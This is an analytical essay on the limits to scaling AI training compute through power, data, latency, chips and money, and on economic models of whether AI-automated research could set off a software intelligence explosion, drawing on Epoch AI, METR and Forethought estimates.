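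Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which needed 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. The researchers expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, low-precision arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

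27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast in a later white paper that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of one nuclear reactor.

The 2024 study projected that the power capacity of data centres in the United States would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW, of which 60 GW would serve purposes other than AI. One company might control a third of the remaining 30 GW and give 80% of its share, or 8 GW, to a single training run. It would have to spread the run over several sites, since a single site would probably have at most 5 GW. Money alone may not make power capacity grow faster. A company can build a gas plant in under two years, but a new transmission line takes about ten, and new power plants recently waited five years on average for a grid connection.

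The data ceiling follows from the Chinchilla results. Training compute C is about 6 × N × D, and the best number of tokens D is about 20 times the number of parameters N, so:

C ≈ 6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens, and a run in mid-2030 that kept to the trend would need about 2,300 trillion. Developers can repeat text or add pictures and video, but nobody knows how much video helps a model to reason, so the range for data spans more than three orders of magnitude.

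Models can also write training data. Epoch AI estimated that generating a good synthetic dataset might take about as much compute as training on it. Doubling the compute required would set the trend back by only five months. DeepMind has already generated data this way, using roughly 100 times as much compute to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero as to train the network. But synthetic data works best where a computer can check the results, as in games, mathematics and programming, and too much synthetic text might make models worse.

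The last limit is the time that training steps take. Chips process text in batches and must finish one batch before they start the next. Each batch passes through the layers in order, and a larger model has more layers and needs more batches. The study put the minimum delay at about 120 millionths of a second for each layer in each batch. At 60 million tokens a batch, the largest possible nine-month training run would use about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) puts the absolute limit at 2 × 10^31 FLOP and the expected start of difficulties at 2 × 10^28, which the trend reaches in late 2027. Larger batches might raise both limits.

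### What companies had built by 2026

So far, construction has matched or exceeded the 2024 projections. The researchers expected AI chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year and the speed of each chip by 44% a year. Together, these rates imply that new computing capacity would grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year, and it has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

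Power has grown faster than the study assumed. By its figures, the leading AI company would have about 10 GW in 2030. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take the equivalent of almost 20 million H100 chips, about as many as the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the largest would reach 20 million in early 2029. Known plans fall short of this trend, which would give 6 million by January 2028, when Meta's Hyperion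 should reach 3.7 million. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a company would need to have started already to beat Hyperion by then.

Epoch AI estimates that the 1.1 GW Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, costs $35 billion. At that price per gigawatt, the 5.6 GW needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost nearly $180 billion.

### The price of a single run

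Costs rise 3.5× a year and compute per dollar rises 1.49× a year, so compute should grow 5.2× a year, which is close to the observed rate. If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million hours of H100 time. At about $2 an hour, that is $490 million. In 2026 the world's spending on AI chips and data centres approached $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI describes as almost 1% of world output. Taking world output as a constant $110 trillion, the time from Grok 4 until one run costs 1% of it is:

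ln($1,100 billion / $0.49 billion) / ln 3.5 ≈ 6.2 years

That puts the date in September 2031, less than five years from now.

| Date | Compute at 5× a year (FLOP) | Cost at 3.5× a year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (Grok 4) | 5 × 10^26 | $0.49 billion | 0.0004% |
| July 2027 | 1.3 × 10^28 | $6 billion | 0.005% |
| July 2029 | 3 × 10^29 | $74 billion | 0.07% |
| July 2031 | 8 × 10^30 | $900 billion | 0.8% |
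| July 2033 | 2 × 10^32 | $11 trillion | 10% |

The date is less sensitive to the starting cost than to the growth rate. Epoch AI's low and high assumptions about GPT-4.5's cluster size, duration and hourly price put its cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, or roughly a factor of three either way. An error of that size in Grok 4's cost would move the date by about eleven months. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found growth equal to 2.8× a year, which would delay the date until late 2032.

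These are rental prices, but someone must first buy the chips. If Grok 4's training had lasted 100 days, it would have needed about 100,000 chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $3 billion, six times the rental cost of the run. If this ratio holds, the chips for one run will cost 1% of world output by early 2030. The owner can use them for other work afterwards, but must raise the money at the start.

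### A growing share of the world's chips

Compute for the largest runs grows 5× a year and new chip capacity grows 2.5×, so the share of the world's chips that one run needs doubles every year, as long as runs don't get longer. Grok 4's 100,000 chips were about 1% of the roughly 10 million H100-equivalents in use in mid-2025. If the share kept doubling, it would reach 26% in spring 2030 and 100% in early 2032. The 2024 study's central estimate of the share one run could get is also 26%, with a range of 16% to 40%.

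Training for a year instead of 100 days would cut the number of chips needed by a factor of 3.65, which would postpone these dates by less than two years. Few developers would want to train for longer than a year, because better methods would appear before they finished.

The leading companies face the same limit across all their work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their combined use starts at 20% and grows 4× a year while the world total grows 3×, they will use about 80% within five years. If the world total grows only 2.5× a year, they will reach that share in about three years.

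After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Multiplying that 1.7× growth by the 1.49× yearly growth in capacity per dollar gives the 2.5× growth in new capacity. For new capacity to grow 5× a year, spending would have to grow 3.4× a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $11 trillion in 2029, or a tenth of world output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. It does not predict a sudden stop, because even constant spending would keep adding chips.

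### Training against serving users

Companies also need the same chips to answer users' requests. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4× a year, while demand, measured in tokens, grows about 10×, so the ratio of demand to capacity would roughly triple each year. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, well above the estimated demand of 200 million to 4 billion, but only 500 million for the very long requests that coding agents can send. These estimates are rough because companies don't publish which models they run for users, and a smaller model can often replace a larger one.

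There were clear signs of a compute shortage in 2026. The price of renting a chip rose by about 30%, which cancels most of a year's improvement in performance per dollar. Anthropic cut its users' quotas during busy hours and agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year for data centre capacity. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, but its customers still asked for more. Engineers have found ways to run more agents on the same compute. Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6× in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6×.

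A shortage suggests that customers will pay for more chips, which helps to finance growth. But chips that are serving customers can't be used for training. The 2024 study assumed that a company could give 80% of its compute to one run. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute, and about $9 billion of that, or 56%, went to research. Denain and Wu point out that this research also includes experiments, data generation and unreleased models, all before the final run. If the final run took half of the research compute, it would get 28% of the company's total. The study's limits on training compute from power and chips would then fall by a factor of nearly three. At the trend rate, training compute grows by that much in about eight months.

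### Who pays

The largest companies have so far financed the expansion mostly from their profits. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon plans $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta as much as $135 billion. But Epoch AI projected in June that spending by the five biggest cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to expand further.

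Epoch AI warned in May that this spending was not guaranteed to grow rapidly after 2026. A cutback would not affect training runs immediately, because companies would probably finish the data centres already under construction. Anthropic's spending, at least, had not slowed by the autumn. Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its yearly spending has been growing 4×.

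Developers risk buying too much compute because they have to order it before they know what their revenue will be when they use it. According to Fortune, Amodei has to weigh Anthropic's tenfold yearly revenue growth against the one to two years it takes to build or reserve a data centre. If a company orders enough compute for another tenfold year and its revenue grows only fivefold, it has bought twice what it can afford.

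Revenue covers the cost of serving users, but it has not covered research as well. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model, and spent $4 billion on compute to serve users. The remaining $2 billion had to pay for staff, marketing and everything else. At the year's average rate, research compute alone would have cost nearly $4 billion over those months.

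OpenAI's plans seem to allow for slower growth. Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER* quotes a press report in which the company's spending on research compute rises from about $25 billion in 2026 to $121 billion in 2028, hardly grows in 2029 and then falls. From 2026 to 2028, spending grows 2.2× a year. With improving chips, that buys about 3.3× more compute each year, but only about 1.5× more in 2029. Such plans change quickly, and this one is reported third-hand, but staying on the trend of 5× a year would require a much steeper budget.

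### Larger runs or new ideas

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would take until around 2050. With constant budgets and chips improving 1.49× a year, a 10,000-fold rise would take 23 years instead of about six, which is consistent with that date.

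The same essay predicts that natural text will run out at about the same time. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and those of 2028 at 2 × 10^28, which is growth of just under 4× a year. It projects that there will be enough data for the 2026 models, but that the 2028 models will need 4.5 times as much as is available.

People also disagree about whether larger runs are still worth their price. Under the scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before. In late 2024, as Transformer reports, headlines went further and declared scaling dead, and a few months later many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Sutskever has also expressed doubts about further scaling.

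Those headlines were at least premature. Developers went back to building larger models, and the best scores on the capabilities index have since stayed on or above their trend. It's unclear how much the extra pre-training contributed, because developers improved reinforcement learning and data at the same time. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities that pre-training had already created. If so, reasoning models can't make up for a slowdown in pre-training for long. But models have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, so pre-training had evidently created a great deal of ability for reasoning training to bring out.

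Optimists reply that new methods have always arrived in time. Deep learning, the transformer and reasoning models each started a new period of growth, and reasoning models arrived after the best scores had barely risen for much of the time since GPT-4. The optimists' best example is GPT-5's saving in pre-training.

However, three successes are little evidence. If a new method had only an even chance of arriving in time on each occasion, all three would still arrive one time in eight. The count also leaves out the years when researchers needed a breakthrough and none came. Researchers had backpropagation in 1986, but it did not beat the older methods of computer vision until 2012. The successful methods also had no deadline to meet. Even the largest runs cost a trivial share of world output, so companies could keep scaling up while researchers looked for new methods.

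By the early 2030s that cushion would be gone. Progress would then slow unless a new method arrived within a few years, and the Lindy rule gives only a 25% chance of a successor to the transformer by 2029. Smaller inventions could be enough to sustain progress, and AI may speed up the search for them. But researchers need compute to test ideas, so a shortage would make new methods both more valuable and harder to find.

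## Economic models of AI research done by AI

Shortages of money, chips and power could slow progress in the early 2030s, but progress could speed up before then if AI takes over the search for better methods. People used to do nearly all of that research, and companies kept hiring more of them. According to figures Tadepalli collected, research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.3× a year since ChatGPT's release. AI now does a growing share of the work, and when better methods let models run on less compute, a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips. If this feedback loop were strong enough, progress would keep accelerating without new hardware or staff, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion.

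### The growth model

Most analyses adapt a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a given amount of compute, and let L be research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a fourfold improvement in software halves its growth rate unless research effort rises.

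For growth to stay constant, effort has to rise just fast enough to cancel that drag, which means that λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives:

r = λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

Each doubling of research effort then brings r doublings of software, and an analyst can estimate r from two growth rates without knowing λ or β.

If AI does all the research and L rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. In the examples below, β is 0.5 and software initially improves 2.7-fold a year, as in the 2024 estimate for language models.

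| λ | r | Growth rate after a 1,000-fold improvement | Time to improve 1,000-fold | Time to improve a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | half the starting rate | 10 years | 30 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | unchanged | 6.9 years | 13.8 years |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | twice the starting rate | 5 years | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 2 | 32 times the starting rate | 1.9 years | 2 years |

In the last two rows, the formula reaches infinity after ten years and two years respectively, though real software would reach some limit first. When r is only slightly above 1, growth accelerates slowly. With r at 1.2, the first doubling of software raises the growth rate by only 7%.

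### Estimates on both sides of 1

Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency (0.92) by that of research staff (0.86), both in natural logarithms per year. Other researchers have estimated r for computer chess (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) and computer vision (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). Ho and Whitfill (2025) covered vision, language models and reinforcement learning in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range for AI software but no central estimate.

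| Estimate | Software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several kinds | none given | 1–4 |

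These estimates depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. Eth and Davidson objected that the usual figure for language models, about 3× a year, was too low. With Anson Ho's later best guess of 10× a year, Tadepalli's method would give an r of 2.7. But with training compute held fixed, efficiency may have doubled only every 13 months, which would give 0.74. That last figure is rough because the two growth rates in the ratio cover different years, but the choice of efficiency estimate is enough to move r across the threshold.

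Tadepalli also thinks the standard model leaves something out. It treats research effort as a single quantity, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides research into many tasks that all have to be done. AI can do some of them, and people do the rest. If AI does a share α of the tasks at no cost and the human staff stays the same size, research effort can rise at most by this factor:

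(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how well extra work on one task can make up for less on another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 6× when AI can do half the tasks and about 370× when it can do 90% of them. If σ is zero, so that no such substitution is possible, the limits fall to 2× and 10×.

An explosion in this model requires AI to take over new tasks fast enough and to get cheaper fast enough at the tasks it already does. Tadepalli used METR's time horizons and the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the remaining human work. That is probably fast enough, but the rate at which AI gets cheaper is close to the borderline. Both conditions held in 49% of his 200,000 simulations, though he warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion. They held in none of the fifth of simulations with the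 slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### Experiments and hardware

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. AI researchers can seldom tell whether an idea works without trying it, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, states this objection with a standard economic formula. The speed of progress Y depends on compute K and research labour L:

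Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If K and today's speed are both set at 1 and L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and Y approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). An estimate from American manufacturing puts ρ at about −0.4, which would cap AI progress at nearly 6 times today's speed however many AI researchers there were. Economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which give ceilings from about 2 to 100 times today's speed.

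Davidson doubts that those estimates apply. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than improving them. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. More efficient algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

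Sceptics can answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest models, and that efficiency gains don't let researchers run more of these. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though such experiments became scarcer because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's stock of chips. This reply is weaker if much of the measured progress came from running the transformer at ever larger scale, because that progress depended on hardware growth, which an intelligence explosion would have to do without.

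The available data don't settle whether labour can replace compute in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, compiled figures on compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data implied that labour could replace compute in their basic model, but not when they allowed for the growing size of the leading models.

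A separate problem is that past gains depended on the scale of the final training run, not just on experiments. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by training compute. Beyond that level, even perfect research would gain nothing without more chips. They add that researchers may have favoured methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing, and might find other kinds if that growth stopped. Forethought points out that larger training runs may also make new kinds of improvement possible, so there might be more to discover if an intelligence explosion began later, with more hardware.

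Davidson and Ho disagree about how strongly compute limits progress, but they give similar probabilities for very rapid progress. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. In Epoch AI's February 2026 reassessment, Ho, who expects compute to be a strong constraint, gives a similar outcome about a 15% chance.

An acceleration could also begin and then stall. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute a model needs, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Reducing that process's compute to zero would double overall efficiency, but further progress would then depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work whose results a computer can check quickly, such as tuning the code that runs on a chip, and less with new designs, which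 take longer to test.

### Coordinating a million researchers

Jones's model allows for duplicated work but puts no limit on speed, so with enough researchers, software could double in ten minutes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity that quickly, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

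AI research has similar limits. Each step of a training run depends on the one before it, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any of them. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

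The outcome then depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on fixed hardware.

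AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately, so Trammell thinks the switch from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump. However, copies of one model also tend to share the same blind spots, and nobody has measured the net effect. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and finding the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

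### Speed-ups measured so far

In a July 2026 Epoch AI study, Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa looked for signs of faster work in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They took 7,524 code changes merged between April 2025 and June 2026 and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each one. They then added up the estimates for each working day of 41 core contributors.

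| Quarter | Working days studied | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of unaided work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The rise came suddenly at the start of 2026, after two flat quarters. Its size is less certain, because the highest of the three estimates for a typical change was 2.5 times the lowest. The study also gives only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or chosen simpler designs rather than spend all those hours.

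Trials that compare work with and without AI avoid this problem, but they have become harder to run. A METR trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. In METR's follow-up trial, many developers refused to do half their tasks without AI, even for $50 an hour. METR (2026) found that 30–50% of participants left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The follow-up therefore misses the people and tasks that gain most from AI, so its results probably understate the speed-up.

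Other figures come from the companies or from their staff's own impressions. Technical workers who answered a METR survey in 2026 put their gain at 1.4× to 2×. Anthropic's researchers put theirs at about 4×, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies more than a doubling of researchers' total output, if the code is as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree. The objection to the Codex figures applies here too, since people tend to write more code when it takes less effort.

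Cunningham and colleagues compare such speed-ups with what an explosion would need. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute and that r is 1. Each extra point then has to raise research effort by about 15% (1/6.5) to produce the next one. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so research effort would have had to grow nearly 12-fold between the two releases. Even Anthropic's figure of 4× works out to only 9% a point, and the METR survey's range to 2–4%.

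They conclude that AI progress had not yet become self-sustaining, though the effect of each point is probably growing. This conclusion is sensitive to their r of 1, which assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year. At 10× a year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% a point, which Anthropic's figure would pass but the survey's would not.

A large speed-up can also happen without an explosion. If λ is 0.6, a one-time doubling of research effort raises the growth rate by about half, but the effect fades as ideas get harder to find. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 is consistent with either a temporary boost of this kind or the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

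### Research speed and effects on the world

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on what models can do. The economy fits that view so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

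Software progress inside AI companies could speed up greatly even if most workplaces changed little. The feedback loop of AI improving AI research needs only models that are good at such research and a few companies willing to use them, and AI companies adopt new models sooner than anyone else. But if these companies also needed more chips, they would depend on customers' spending to pay for them, so the pace of organisational change among customers would limit their research too.

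### Whether anyone would see it coming

The past trend can't show whether r is above or below 1. As long as companies hired researchers at a steady rate, software would have improved along a straight line on a logarithmic chart whether r was 0.8 or 1.2. The two cases diverge only once AI supplies most of the research effort, so even accurate forecasts of progress up to that point wouldn't show whether an explosion would follow.

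An explosion driven by software might also come without the usual warning signs, because it needs no jump in chip sales, power use or staff numbers. The first input to change would most likely be the compute that companies use to run AI researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on its share of research spending. Related figures are occasionally published. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, a change that charts of training compute would not show.

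Insiders can see more, but they might also miss the start of an acceleration. If r were 1.2, the growth rate would rise by 7% per doubling, which is far too little to notice when estimates of that rate differ by an order of magnitude. If r were 2, the growth rate would rise by 41% with the first doubling, and the company's staff would probably notice within a year. This most dangerous case would also give them the least warning, because the formula would reach infinity about a year later.

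People close to the field disagree about what to expect. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system would not guarantee an explosion, since r could still be below 1.

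Companies could reduce the uncertainty by measuring and publishing how much each new model adds to research effort. If that figure rose smoothly from 9% per point towards the threshold, the acceleration would be a threshold effect that people could see coming. They would still need to know where the threshold was, which depends on the rate of algorithmic progress.
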